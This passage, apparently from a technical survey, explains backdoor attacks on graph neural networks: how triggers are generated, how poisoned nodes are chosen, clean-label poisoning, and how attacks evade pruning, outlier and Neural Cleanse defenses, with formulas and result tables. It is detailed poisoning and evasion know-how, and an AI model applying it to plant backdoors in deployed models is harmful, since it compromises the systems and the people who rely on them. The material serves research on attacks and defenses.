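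A shape that never occurs in clean data is also easy to detect. In *Stealthy Yet Effective*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an anomaly detector on the AIDS dataset. Graphs with random triggers, rare motifs or triggers from a generator all had clearly higher anomaly scores than clean graphs. A more common motif was harder to detect but weakened the attack.

### Choosing which graphs to poison

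The attacks described so far poison randomly chosen graphs. In *Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification via Data Augmentation and Dynamic Poisoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead looked for the graphs that are most effective for training the backdoor into the model. They also replaced the subgraph with changes that developers commonly make to graphs to create extra training data.

They tested three such triggers:

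- The similarity trigger removes up to two links between the least similar nodes and adds up to two between the most similar unlinked ones.
- The degree trigger deletes links at random, favoring those between nodes with few links.
- The masking trigger sets some of the less influential features of low-degree nodes to zero.

The degree trigger can remove many of a graph's links. The lower the average degree of a link's two endpoints, the more likely the trigger is to remove it, with a chance of 80% at the lowest average in the graph. In a molecule where these averages range from 1.5 to 3, a link with an average of 2 has a 47% chance of removal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe their triggers as stealthy, but they tested this only by measuring clean accuracy, not by running a detector.

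To choose graphs, they counted forgetting events, which occur when the model gives a poisoned graph the target label after one pass through the training data and a different label after the next. Over $R$ passes, the count for graph $n$ is

$$F_n = \sum_{r=1}^{R-1} \mathbb{I}\left(\hat{y}_n^{r} = y_t \text{ and } \hat{y}_n^{r+1} \neq y_t\right)$$

where $\hat{y}_n^{r}$ is the predicted label after pass $r$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. On PROTEINS, 38% of the graphs had at least one such event. Graphs that the model never forgets contribute little to the backdoor, so the attacker discards those with the lowest counts, replaces them with others at random and trains again.

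Wang, Zhang and colleagues repeated this for 40 rounds. They started by replacing half of the poisoned graphs in each round, then replaced fewer after a clear rise in the success rate and more when it barely changed. If the rate fell by more than five points, they went back to the previous set. At the end, they kept the set with the highest success rate.

The next table separates the effect of the trigger from the effect of selecting which graphs to poison. All rows are for a GCN, and the attacker chose the poisoned graphs at random in every row except the last. The similarity trigger had an intensity of 10%.

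| Attack success rate (%) | PROTEINS | NCI1 | Mutagenicity | ENZYMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 72.6 | 72.9 | 77.0 | 52.5 |
| Motif | 88.4 | 97.3 | 85.4 | 72.9 |
| Similarity trigger | 87.6 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 79.7 |
| Similarity trigger, selected graphs | 94.7 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 83.1 |

Selection raised the similarity trigger's success rate by 3 to 9 points. Without it, the trigger did no better than the motif on PROTEINS and clearly worse on NCI1. The paper's main comparison uses selection only with the new triggers, which makes them look stronger than they are. The similarity trigger also lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 to 4.8 points, while the degree trigger lowered it by less than one point.

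Results for the older attacks vary a lot between research groups. On Mutagenicity with a GIN, random subgraphs succeeded 98% of the time in tests by Xu and colleagues but only 78% in tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. This 20-point gap is larger than most improvements reported for new attacks.

Other attackers choose graphs that the model is uncertain about. Wang, Sun and colleagues pick those with the lowest confidence for their true class, and *Boosting Clean Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* picks either low-confidence graphs or ones the model often forgets during training. Both attacks leave the labels unchanged, which makes the choice of graphs more important.

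### Could an attacker rewire a real graph?

In an average Twitter graph, a trigger covering 20% of the nodes has 13 nodes and accounts for only 4% of the node pairs. Inserting it changes about 38 of roughly 1,000 links, because many of the trigger's links already exist there. A 19-node trigger changes about 83. The replacement changes a larger share of a small graph, and if a graph has fewer nodes than the trigger, Zhang and colleagues' procedure replaces the whole graph.

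The harder problem is whether the attacker can make these changes. A contributor who submits training graphs can draw them however they like, but at test time a platform probably builds the graph from its own records. The 13 random nodes include the fake user only about one time in five, so the attacker usually has to make other people follow and unfollow each other, which is feasible only if the attacker also controls those accounts. On Bitcoin, the links record past payments, which nobody can delete.

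Adding new nodes avoids this problem. *BadImplant* (Khan, Miah and Bi, 2026) attaches a random subgraph to each poisoned graph and keeps all the original links. The attack plants several triggers in one model, each with its own target class, and the paper found that replacing links distorted the graphs and made the triggers interfere with one another. It reports high success rates for every target class on five datasets, but these rates are inflated because the tests included graphs that already belonged to the target class.

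An attacker on a social network can register fake accounts and link them to each other without changing anyone else's connections. But Khan and colleagues set the trigger size relative to the average graph size, so attacking users with large networks requires more fake accounts.

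## What do attackers gain by generating a trigger for each target?

Most attacks on whole graphs choose the trigger's shape without regard to the graph that will receive it. In 2020, Xi and colleagues introduced GTA (graph trojaning attack), which instead trains a small network, called a trigger generator, to build a separate trigger for each target. Generated triggers had a success rate up to 21 percentage points higher than a single optimized trigger, and they left defenders without a repeated pattern to look for. They also had weaknesses, so later attackers added constraints to the generator to remove them.

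### Optimizing the trigger and the model together

Because GTA's attacker does not know which classifier the user will add to the pretrained GNN, the attacker cannot optimize the final label and works with the vector that the GNN gives a whole graph. Let $f_\theta(G)$ be that vector for a GNN with parameters $\theta$, and let $m(G; g_t)$ be graph $G$ after the attacker inserts the trigger $g_t$. GTA uses two losses:

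$$\ell_{atk} = \mathbb{E}_{G, G'} \left\| f_\theta(m(G; g_t)) - f_\theta(G') \right\|_2$$

$$\ell_{ret} = \mathbb{E}_{G} \left\| f_\theta(G) - f_{\theta_0}(G) \right\|_2$$

In the attack loss $\ell_{atk}$, $G$ comes from the other classes and $G'$ from the target class. When this loss is low, graphs with a trigger get nearly the same vectors as clean graphs of the target class, so almost any simple classifier will give both the same label. The retention loss $\ell_{ret}$ keeps the altered model's vectors for clean graphs close to those of the original model $\theta_0$.

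The best trigger depends on the model's parameters, and the parameters depend on the trigger. Xi and colleagues express this as an optimization on two levels:

$$g_t^* = \arg\min_{g_t} \ell_{atk}(\theta^*(g_t), g_t) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(g_t) = \arg\min_\theta \ell_{ret}(\theta, g_t)$$

Optimizing the trigger exactly would require retraining the model after every change to the trigger. Attackers instead alternate between a training step on the model's parameters, with the trigger fixed, and a step on the trigger, evaluated at the parameters the model would have after one more training step. The parameters drift from those that full training would produce, so about every 20 rounds the attackers train the model fully on the current trigger. Taking more parameter steps for each trigger step preserves more clean accuracy but lowers the attack success rate.

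The published formulas seem incomplete. The retention loss for graph classification does not contain the trigger and is already zero for the original model, so minimizing it would never teach the model to respond to a trigger. The working attack presumably also trains the model on triggered graphs, perhaps during the periodic full training.

### Building a trigger from the subgraph it replaces

The generator starts from the subgraph that the trigger will replace. An attention network computes an encoding $z_i$ for each node $i$ of that subgraph from its features, its links and its surroundings in the larger graph. The trigger has one node for each node it replaces, and the encodings determine the trigger's links and features:

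$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \cos(W_c z_i, W_c z_j) \geq 0.5, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$$\tilde{X}_i = \sigma(W_f z_i + b_f)$$

Here $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ records whether trigger nodes $i$ and $j$ are linked, and $\tilde{X}_i$ holds the features of node $i$. The attacker trains the matrices $W_c$ and $W_f$ and the vector $b_f$.

Suppose that $W_c$ maps the encodings of three nodes to $(1, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0, 1)$. The cosine similarities are 0.8 for nodes 1 and 2, 0.6 for nodes 2 and 3, and 0 for nodes 1 and 3. Only the first two exceed 0.5, so the trigger is a chain of two links. If another graph gives $(0.6, 0.8)$ for the third node, all three similarities exceed 0.5 and the trigger is a triangle. The same generator thus builds different shapes for different graphs.

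The attacker also has to choose which subgraph to replace. GTA picks the one that has the same number of nodes as the trigger and needs the fewest links added or deleted to match it. Even finding an exact copy of a given subgraph is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Xi and colleagues adapt a standard backtracking search that abandons a partial match once it is worse than the best complete match found so far.

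GTA generates a trigger from a subgraph, but its search for that subgraph depends on the trigger. It therefore starts from a random subgraph, then alternates between generating a trigger for the current subgraph and finding the subgraph most like that trigger, for up to three rounds.

### How much did tailoring add?

Xi and colleagues compared GTA with two attacks that use one trigger for every target. The simpler attack uses a complete subgraph and optimizes a single feature vector shared by all its nodes. The other optimizes the trigger's links and each node's features. The table shows the success rates of the three attacks in percent and GTA's loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

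| Task | Complete subgraph | One optimized trigger | GTA | Accuracy loss, GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinMal (Windows programs) | 87.2 | 94.4 | 100 | 0.0 |
| AIDS (molecules) | 89.4 | 95.5 | 98.0 | 1.4 |
| Toxicant (molecules) | 80.2 | 85.5 | 99.8 | 0.4 |
| Bitcoin (transactions in one network) | 52.1 | 68.6 | 89.7 | 0.9 |
| Facebook (pages in one network) | 42.6 | 59.6 | 69.1 | 2.4 |

The top three rows cover graph classification, with three-node triggers and an attacker who has 1% of the task's data. Tailoring the trigger to each target added between 2.5 and 14.3 points over one optimized trigger. The gain was larger on average in node classification, at 21.1 points on Bitcoin and 9.5 on Facebook. Xi and colleagues suggest this is because large networks vary more from place to place.

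"Graph Backdoor" summarizes its graph classification results as a success rate above 91.4% with an accuracy loss below 1.4 points, but these figures come from different settings. The 91.4% is for the AIDS task when the attacker had only 0.2% of the data, and accuracy fell by 2.1 points in that setting. With 5% of the data, GTA succeeded on every triggered graph in both molecule tasks and reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The attack also worked on a publicly available pretrained molecular model and on repackaged Android apps.

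The node classification figures, 89.7% and 69.1%, come from attacks with a harder goal than those in most later papers. The attacker replaces a six-node subgraph of the existing network and tries to change the label of every unlabeled node within reach of message passing. Enlarging the trigger helps only up to a point, because a larger trigger also has more nodes around it whose labels must change. The attacker can also see the classifier in this setting. Xi and colleagues attribute the weaker result on Facebook to its features, which can only be 0 or 1.

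Tailoring also helped GTA evade a defense. Neural Cleanse, developed for image models, searches for the smallest change that makes a model assign inputs from all other classes to a given class, and treats an unusually small change as a sign of a backdoor. Xi and colleagues adapted it to graphs. On Toxicant, the models backdoored with a single trigger showed this sign, but the one backdoored by GTA looked like a clean model, even when the search allowed a different trigger for each graph.

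### One optimized node for every target

An attacker can also optimize a trigger without tailoring it. Chen and colleagues did this in 2022 with the single trigger node that exploits the weights of an unmodified GCN. They look for one set of features that will move any node to a chosen class $t$. The margin they try to lower is

$$m_{t,c}^v = \min_{x^u} \left( h_c^v - h_t^v \right)$$

where $h_c^v$ is the score that node $v$ gets for class $c$ once the attacker links it to the trigger node, and $x^u$ ranges over all feature vectors with $q$ features switched on. The attack succeeds on $v$ if the margin is negative for every class other than $t$.

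Chen and colleagues find the features quickly by minimizing the sum of the other classes' margins over the target. This can leave one class ahead of the target, as when margins of −3 and +1 add up to −2. Their slower method starts with no features and uses the gradients of the full network to switch on the most useful one at each of $q$ steps.

One trigger node per class is enough to control every class, and clean accuracy cannot fall, since the model stays as it was.

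Linking the same trigger node to many targets would weaken it. In a GCN, if the target has four links, the trigger node's weight falls from 0.316 when it has one link to $1/\sqrt{5 \cdot 10} = 0.141$ when it has nine. The attacker does better with a separate copy for each target, but a defender could notice many identical new nodes. Chen and colleagues linked the trigger node to one target at a time by default, so their success rates do not reflect this weakening.

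### Making trigger nodes resemble their targets

In 2023, Dai and colleagues tested GTA on OGB-arxiv, a large network, by linking a generated three-node trigger to each poisoned node and training a GraphSAGE model. GTA succeeded 94.8% of the time with 2,400 poisoned nodes but only 37.4% with 80. Its trigger nodes were also unlike the nodes they attached to, and when the defender deleted the 10% of links that joined the least similar nodes, the success rate fell from 94.8% to 1.4%.

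The attack that Dai and colleagues built in response, UGBA (unnoticeable graph backdoor attack), selects its poisoned nodes instead of drawing them at random. A random choice can waste part of the budget on nodes that are nearly alike. UGBA first trains a GCN on the known labels and uses it to compute a vector for each unlabeled node. It then divides the nodes of each class except the target class into clusters with K-means, which groups nearby vectors around a center. Each node gets the score

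$$m(v) = \left\| h_v - h_{center} \right\|_2 + \lambda \cdot \deg(v)$$

where $h_v$ is the node's vector, $h_{center}$ is the center of its cluster and $\deg(v)$ is its number of links. A node near the center is typical of many others, and a node with few links spreads its false label to few neighbors. The paper describes choosing the nodes with the highest scores, but both terms are low for good candidates, so the lowest scores must be meant. Each cluster gets an equal share of the budget. With 160 poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv and 39 classes to draw from, that is about four nodes per class.

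UGBA's generator is a small feed-forward network that takes only the target's own features and produces the features and links of three trigger nodes. The attacker trains it against a surrogate GCN, with five training steps on the surrogate for each step on the generator. The generator's main loss measures how far the surrogate is from assigning the target class, and it covers every node in the training graph so that the triggers also work on nodes the attacker has never seen. A further loss penalizes unlike neighbors:

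$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{v} \sum_{(j,k) \in E_v} \max\left(0,\ T - \cos(x_j, x_k)\right)$$

$E_v$ contains the links inside the trigger for node $v$ and the link that attaches the trigger to $v$. If the threshold $T$ is 0.5, a link between nodes with a similarity of 0.3 adds 0.2, and a link with a similarity above 0.5 adds nothing. Dai and colleagues set $T$ to 0.8 on OGB-arxiv and 0.5 on the other three datasets.

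The penalty encourages similarity but does not guarantee it. On Cora, Pan and Chen found that these trigger nodes had similarity far below the threshold, though close to the average for ordinary nodes.

The next table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over a GCN, a GraphSAGE model and a GAT. In the pruned columns, the defender has deleted the roughly 10% of links that connect the least similar nodes.

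| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | GTA | UGBA | GTA, pruned | UGBA, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 90.3 | 97.0 | 17.6 | 98.9 |
| PubMed | 40 | 86.6 | 92.3 | 28.1 | 92.9 |
| Flickr | 80 | 88.6 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 90.3 |
| OGB-arxiv | 160 | 75.0 | 96.6 | 0.0 | 93.1 |

Most of the success GTA still has on Cora and PubMed after pruning is probably ordinary misclassification, because triggers with random links and features succeeded 17% and 22% of the time on those datasets under the same defense.

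These results do not isolate how much the similarity constraint lowers the success rate, because UGBA also chooses its poisoned nodes better than GTA does. The constraint's effect is easiest to see where GTA already worked almost perfectly, as on Flickr with a GCN and no defense, where UGBA's success rate was 3 points lower. Pruning lowered UGBA's rate by another 7 points on Flickr and 3.5 on OGB-arxiv. The drop on Flickr came mainly from the GAT, where the rate was 72% with a spread of 28 points over five runs.

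The constraint is harder to meet with very small triggers. On OGB-arxiv, when the defender pruned links and discarded the labels of the nodes they connected, the attack succeeded only 65.2% of the time with one trigger node, about 18 points less than without a defense. With two trigger nodes, it succeeded 94.0% of the time, about 5 points less than without a defense. UGBA lowered clean accuracy on OGB-arxiv by 1.4 points, while GTA had almost no effect on it. UGBA took 42 seconds to train, compared with 38 for GTA.

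### Making triggers pass as ordinary data

Cosine similarity compares the direction of two feature vectors and ignores their magnitude. A target with features $(1, 2)$ and a trigger node with features $(50, 100)$ have a similarity of exactly 1. In a linear GNN, the trigger node's features also produce a shift fifty times as large as $(1, 2)$ would, so a generator that only has to meet a cosine threshold tends to produce feature vectors with very large magnitudes.

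Zhang and Dai (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, showed that this makes the triggers easy to find. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it, on the poisoned PubMed graph. Autoencoders reconstruct unusual nodes badly, and removing the 3% of nodes with the worst reconstruction cut GTA's success rate from 87% to zero and UGBA's from 92% to zero. Removing them hardly affected random triggers with ordinary features, but those had succeeded only about 30% of the time.

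Their attack, DPGBA (distribution-preserving graph backdoor attack), trains the generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell trigger nodes from real ones. The two networks optimize the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_{\theta_g} \max_{\theta_d} \sum_{v \in V_s} \log f_d(v) + \sum_{g} \log\left(1 - f_d(g)\right)$$

Here $f_d$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that its input is real, $V_s$ is a set of real nodes and $g$ runs over the generated triggers. Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters $\theta_d$ to raise this quantity and the generator's parameters $\theta_g$ to lower it, which pushes the triggers toward features that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones. A generator could also pass the discriminator by imitating outliers in the real data, so Zhang and Dai use an autoencoder to exclude badly reconstructed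 nodes from $V_s$.

In-distribution triggers give the victim's model less to learn from. Zhang and Dai found that the discriminator alone left the attack weaker than GTA or UGBA, so they added terms to the generator's loss:

- One term rewards triggers that give different targets similar final vectors, so that the trigger outweighs each target's own features.
- Another pulls these vectors toward those of ordinary nodes in the target class and away from those of other classes.
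- A weight of $e^{-p}$ directs training to the harder targets, where $p$ is the surrogate's probability for the target class. A target at $p = 0.1$ gets a weight of 0.90, and one at $p = 0.9$ gets 0.41.

DPGBA chooses its poisoned nodes at random. The table shows Zhang and Dai's success rates in percent for three-node triggers, averaged over the same three architectures. When the defender removed outliers, the success rates of GTA and UGBA fell to zero on all four datasets, so the last column shows only DPGBA.

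| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | DPGBA, outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 96.7 | 93.9 |
| PubMed | 40 | 88.1 | 92.5 | 92.6 | 91.8 |
| Flickr | 160 | 88.6 | 94.9 | 96.4 | 94.8 |
| OGB-arxiv | 565 | 92.5 | 98.2 | 95.1 | 92.4 |

Without a defense, the in-distribution attack was 3.1 points behind UGBA on OGB-arxiv and level or slightly ahead on the other datasets. Outlier removal lowered its success rate by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. The constraint itself weakens the attack more than these small losses suggest, because the added terms make up for much of its effect. On Flickr, giving the discriminator more weight lowered the success rate without a defense, and the attacker had to raise the weight of the added terms along with it.

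The comparison with the older attacks has some flaws. GTA's result on OGB-arxiv with a GAT, including its spread, is identical in the 2023 and 2024 papers, although the number of poisoned nodes rose from 160 to 565. Several Flickr figures also match to the decimal. Enyan Dai worked on both papers, and some of the earlier results were probably reused. DPGBA also selected its clean nodes with the same type of autoencoder that the defender used to find outliers, which favors the attack, though Zhang and Dai report that its triggers also passed other graph outlier detectors.

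### Several target classes in one model

The generators in GTA, UGBA and DPGBA each produce triggers for one target class. An attacker who wants to choose the class at test time has to plant a separate rule for each class, and each rule needs its own poisoned nodes. Dividing UGBA's 160 poisoned nodes among the 40 classes of OGB-arxiv would leave four for each.

*Multi-target & Multi-trigger Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023), a conference poster, describes two variants. In a one-to-N attack, the value the attacker gives the trigger determines which of N classes the model predicts. In an N-to-one attack, the backdoor works only when all N triggers are present. Success rates in initial experiments reached 99.72%. *Krait* (2024), which attacks a technique for adapting pretrained GNNs, criticizes the poster for using an N of only 2 or 4, too few to cover every class in most datasets.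 The 2024 survey by Yang and colleagues credits MLGB, another attack from that year, with introducing the N-to-N version. In 2026, Khan and colleagues planted several triggers in one graph classification model, a problem they considered unexplored.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Attack by Yourself*, argue that trigger generators struggle as the number of target classes grows, because a typical generator is a simple network with few parameters and no information about what distinguishes the classes. Their attack, EUMC (effective and unnoticeable multi-category attack), takes its triggers from the attacked graph. The attacker collects a pool of subgraphs and measures how attaching each one shifts the model's predicted probabilities, which helps determine the class each subgraph should trigger. For each target node, the attacker then selects a subgraph that belongs to the desired class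 and suits that node.

Subgraphs of the attacked graph should have ordinary features even without a discriminator. They can still be unlike the node they attach to, so the selection step matters. Li and colleagues report that the attack works on several real datasets, against various GNNs and defenses.

Selecting from a pool still tailors the trigger to its target, but with a limited number of triggers. Other evidence suggests that a small pool can be enough. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* varied the number of triggers from 20 to 100 on Cora, and the success rate stayed high and almost constant. Larger triggers raised the success rate, up to a size of five nodes. UGBA's success rate on OGB-arxiv leveled off earlier, at two nodes, but the attacks and datasets differ too much to say why.

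## Can a backdoor be planted without adding nodes or changing labels?

UGBA and DPGBA attach new nodes to the training graph and give the poisoned nodes false labels, which an attacker may be unable to do. Other attacks do neither, and their reported success rates are above 90% on the usual datasets. All of them still have to alter the target's features or neighborhood at test time.

| Restriction | What the attacker changes in training | What the attacker changes at test time |
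|---|---|---|
| No new nodes or links | Features and labels of some nodes | Features of the target |
| No false labels | Features or neighbors of nodes in the target class | Features or neighbors of the target |
| Labels only | Labels of some nodes | Features of the target |

### Writing the trigger into a node's features

The attacker can leave the links unchanged, pick a few features, set them to chosen values on the poisoned nodes, and relabel those nodes. In a citation network, changing the features means adding certain words to certain papers.

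A feature trigger reaches the prediction through the weight that message passing gives to the target's own features, and in a GCN that weight shrinks quickly as the target gains neighbors. Take the earlier example of a one-round GCN in which every ordinary node sends −1 and every neighbor has 10 links. The attacker now overwrites the target's own −1 with a value $t$ instead of linking a new node. The target has $d$ neighbors, so its own weight is $1/(d+1)$ and each neighbor's is $1/\sqrt{11(d+1)}$. The prediction flips when

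$$t > d\sqrt{\frac{d+1}{11}}$$

| Neighbors of the target | Strength needed, new trigger node | Strength needed, edited features |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 27.6 |
| 50 | 21.5 | 107.7 |

Editing a target node's features works as well as adding a node when the target has 3 neighbors, but the edit must be five times as strong when the target has 50, because the neighbors' features dilute it. GraphSAGE avoids much of this dilution by processing a node's own features separately from those of its neighbors.

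The attacker also has to decide which features to use. In their 2021 study of trigger placement, Xu and colleagues used GraphLIME to estimate which features mattered most to the prediction for a single node, then overwrote the highest-ranked ones. Pan and Chen describe SPEAR, a 2025 attack that instead ranks features by their importance across the whole graph, crafts trigger values for the top ones to maximize the success rate, and leaves every link in place. A single ranking puts the trigger in the same feature positions on every node, which should make it easier for a GNN to learn because each position has its own weights.

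An attack that leaves the links unchanged can still have a detectable trigger. In SPEAR, which alters node features, the poisoned nodes were unlike their neighbors on OGB-arxiv but not on Flickr, so a defense that compares neighbors has a much stronger signal on OGB-arxiv.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, tried to keep the trigger values plausible. Their attack uses GNNExplainer to find the most important features of each poisoned node, and sets all of them to one value, their average plus an offset $\psi$. The offset can grow only while three constraints hold:

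- The cosine similarity between the node's old and new features stays above a threshold.
- The new value lies between the smallest and largest values found in the data.
- The new value has the right type, so an atomic number stays a whole number.

The range constraint rules out the very large feature values that made UGBA's triggers detectable. When features can only be 0 or 1, the constraints allow the attacker only to switch features on or off.

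The similarity constraint is weaker than it looks, because it compares the edited node with its original version, while a defender who prunes links compares the node with its neighbors. The other two constraints check one feature at a time, so they can allow combinations that never occur. In the worked example from Dong and colleagues, each atom of a ten-atom molecule has an atomic number, a valence and two coordinates. The attacker gives two atoms the same four values (6, 1, 15.64 and 9.03). The similarity is 0.703, just above the threshold of 0.7, and every value is within range, but the two atoms now occupy the same point.

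That example comes from the version for whole graphs, which picks random nodes, with the number proportional to the graph's size, and leaves the links alone. The version for single nodes also deletes links between the target and its neighbors. As the table above shows, cutting a target from 50 neighbors to 3 lowers the strength needed from 107.7 to 1.8. Deleting links also gives up the restriction, however. The paper reports a success rate above 94%, more than 7 points higher than existing attacks, against randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote.

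A feature trigger suits an attacker who owns the target node, such as a fraudster who can rewrite a fake account's profile or an author who can choose the words of an abstract. The attacker could not write a trigger into somebody else's account. During training, they also need nodes whose features they control and whose labels they can falsify, for instance by reporting their own accounts.

### Why correct labels let a model ignore the trigger

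In a clean-label attack, the attacker poisons only training nodes that already belong to the target class. This method suits attacks on platforms that keep their labels on a protected system or have experts assign them. It also avoids a mismatch between a node's content and its label, which an inspector might notice.

Planting a backdoor without changing labels is difficult because the model can fit correctly labeled nodes without using the trigger. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ that the model gives the training label, and its slope with respect to that label's score is $p - 1$. Suppose a relabeled node looks nothing like the target class, so that $p = 0.02$. The slope is then $-0.98$, and the trigger is the only feature that can account for the label. For a correctly labeled node with $p = 0.95$, the slope is $-0.05$, about a twentieth as large, and the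 model can reduce the remaining loss by relying a little more on ordinary features.

Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*, compared the success of one feature trigger with and without label changes. The table gives success rates in percent for a GraphSAGE model, averaged over all choices of target class.

| | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Flickr |
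|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 80 | 98 | 76 | 99 |
| False labels | 96 | 99 | 82 | 99 |

The results vary widely between classes, which the averages don't show. For one class of Cora, the success rate was 47.6% with correct labels and 98.5% with false ones.

In *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026) found that forbidding label changes weakens attacks that add trigger nodes much more. They ran GTA, UGBA and DPGBA without changing labels, poisoning only labeled nodes of the target class. They also tested a clean-label attack that uses random subgraphs as triggers, which Xu and Picek presented in a 2022 poster. The results on PubMed are in percent.

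| Attack | Success rate, 100 poisoned nodes | Success rate, 300 poisoned nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Random subgraphs | 22.2 | 23.0 |
| GTA | 38.4 | 38.7 |
| UGBA | 71.1 | 71.5 |
| DPGBA | 64.2 | 64.2 |

Tripling the number of poisoned nodes barely changed the results. In Zhang and Dai's tests, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA succeeded on 88 to 93% of PubMed targets with false labels and only 40 poisoned nodes. The 22% success rate for random subgraphs on PubMed may be ordinary misclassification, since the dataset has only three classes. On Flickr and OGB-arxiv, random subgraphs had a success rate of essentially zero.

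Studies disagree on how much correct labels weaken attacks. Xing and colleagues also tested UGBA with correct labels, and it did far better. On PubMed it succeeded 82 to 96% of the time, depending on the victim and the target class, and on Flickr at least 99.8%, compared with 66 to 69% in the 2026 tests. The two groups used different victim models and data splits. In the tests by Xing and colleagues, the model poisoned by UGBA was also about 9 points more accurate on clean PubMed nodes than the model poisoned by their own attack, which suggests that the two models were not trained on the same labels. Correct labels clearly weaken some attacks, but whether older ones generally fail without false labels depends on the setup.

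### Borrowing the trigger from the target class

Image attackers who leave labels unchanged damage the original content of the poisoned images so that the model has to rely on the trigger. Xing and colleagues rejected this approach for graphs because it would make poisoned nodes unlike their neighbors. They instead chose a trigger already associated with the target class.

The attacker finds the target-class training node with the most links and takes its largest feature values, up to a set number (by default 5% of the features, or 25 on PubMed). The attacker copies these values into the same positions on other nodes of the class, without changing links or labels, and later copies them into the target node. If the chosen node has too few nonzero features, the attacker makes up the difference with random values within that node's range.

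When the victim model was ChebNet, a GNN that uses a different type of graph filter, the attack's average success rate was 87.8% on Cora, 98.9% on CiteSeer, 89.1% on PubMed and 98.5% on Flickr. It clearly outperformed clean-label UGBA only on CiteSeer.

In further tests, taking the trigger from the node with the fewest links instead of the most made no consistent difference. The feature values mattered far more. On Flickr, when the attacker used the smallest nonzero values or random ones, the success rate fell to zero for five of the seven target classes. The other two are the largest classes and together hold about two thirds of the training nodes, so some of the remaining success may just come from the model's tendency to predict them. Writing the largest values into random positions also failed for most Flickr classes.

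This pattern suggests that the trigger works largely because its features already favor the target class. Chen and colleagues exploited such preferences in 2022 without any poisoning. Xing and colleagues do not report how often the trigger would succeed on a clean model, so their figures do not show how much of its success comes from the backdoor rather than from this preference.

On Cora, a defense that removed links between dissimilar nodes raised the attack's success rate against GraphSAGE from 69% to 87%, averaged over the target classes. The trigger is in the target node's own features, so the defense removed links to ordinary neighbors that had been diluting the trigger's effect.

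Dai and Sun proposed a semantic trigger for graph classification in 2025. As Zhang, Ma and Dai describe it, the trigger is a type of node that occurs naturally in the data, such as one kind of atom in a set of molecules. The attacker ranks node types by degree centrality, which is based on how many links a node has, and inserts the chosen type into some graphs of the target class without changing their labels. An inspector would see nothing foreign in these graphs. However, ordinary graphs may also contain a natural trigger, so the model can misclassify them even when no attacker has altered them.

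### Making the model depend on the trigger

BA-Logic, a 2026 attack by Zhang, Ma and Dai, starts from a measurement of whether the victim's model uses the trigger at all. For each poisoned node, they used GNNExplainer to find the three nodes in its neighborhood that contributed most to the prediction, then counted how many were trigger nodes. On Cora, the resulting rate was 12.3% for random subgraphs, 21.0% for GTA, 33.8% for DPGBA and 42.4% for UGBA. The attacks rank in the same order by success rate on PubMed, but this comparison is loose because it covers only four attacks and uses two different datasets.

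BA-Logic then changes both the choice of nodes and the training of the trigger generator. It scores each labeled node of the target class with a GCN trained on clean data:

$$U(v) = \left(1 - p(y_t \mid v)\right) - \sum_{j=1}^{C} p(y_j \mid v) \log p(y_j \mid v)$$

Here $p(y_j \mid v)$ is the probability that the clean model gives class $j$, and $C$ is the number of classes. The last term is the entropy, which is highest when the model is undecided. The attacker poisons the nodes with the highest scores. In a problem with three classes:

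| Probabilities (target class listed first) | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.49 |
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 1.34 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.69 |

A typical member of the class gets the lowest score because its ordinary features already explain its label. A node the clean model is undecided about ranks above one it confidently misclassifies, although the misclassified node has a larger loss and would influence the model more during training. Fan and Dai's earlier clean-label attack, from 2024, used misclassified nodes and a single-node trigger.

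The generator has the same basic design as UGBA's, and the attacker again trains it against a surrogate GCN. BA-Logic adds a loss that makes the trigger important to the prediction. Running GNNExplainer at every step would be slow, so the attack measures the importance of node $u$ for target $v$ by how much the target class's score changes with the node's features:

$$S(v, u) = \left\| \frac{\partial \tilde{y}_v^{t}}{\partial x_u} \right\|_2$$

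Simply maximizing this for the trigger would let the gradients grow without limit and ruin the model. The loss instead asks the trigger nodes to exceed the clean nodes by a margin $T$:

$$\mathcal{L}_A = \sum_{v} \max\left(0,\ T - \left(\sum_{u \in g_v} S(v, u) - \sum_{c \in N(v)} S(v, c)\right)\right)$$

$N(v)$ now stands for all the clean nodes that can reach $v$ through message passing. On Cora, the margin is 32. If the trigger nodes have a total importance of 40 and the clean nodes 15, the gap is 25 and the loss is 7. Once the gap reaches 32, the loss is zero. On OGB-arxiv, where the trigger has more neighbors to outweigh, the margin is 72. The generator's full objective adds the usual loss that pushes predictions toward the target class and a penalty for trigger nodes that differ from their neighbors.

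It is less obvious how a trigger's features can raise this importance. In the simplified linear GNN from earlier, the gradient for node $u$ is its path weight times the classifier's weight vector, neither of which depends on the features, so the generator could change the importance only through the links inside the trigger. In a real GNN, the features also determine which hidden units the nonlinear function leaves active, and much of the loss's effect has to come from changing which units are active.

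The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over a GCN, a GAT and a GIN, when attackers cannot change labels. The attackers poisoned 100 nodes in Cora and PubMed and 200 in the other datasets.

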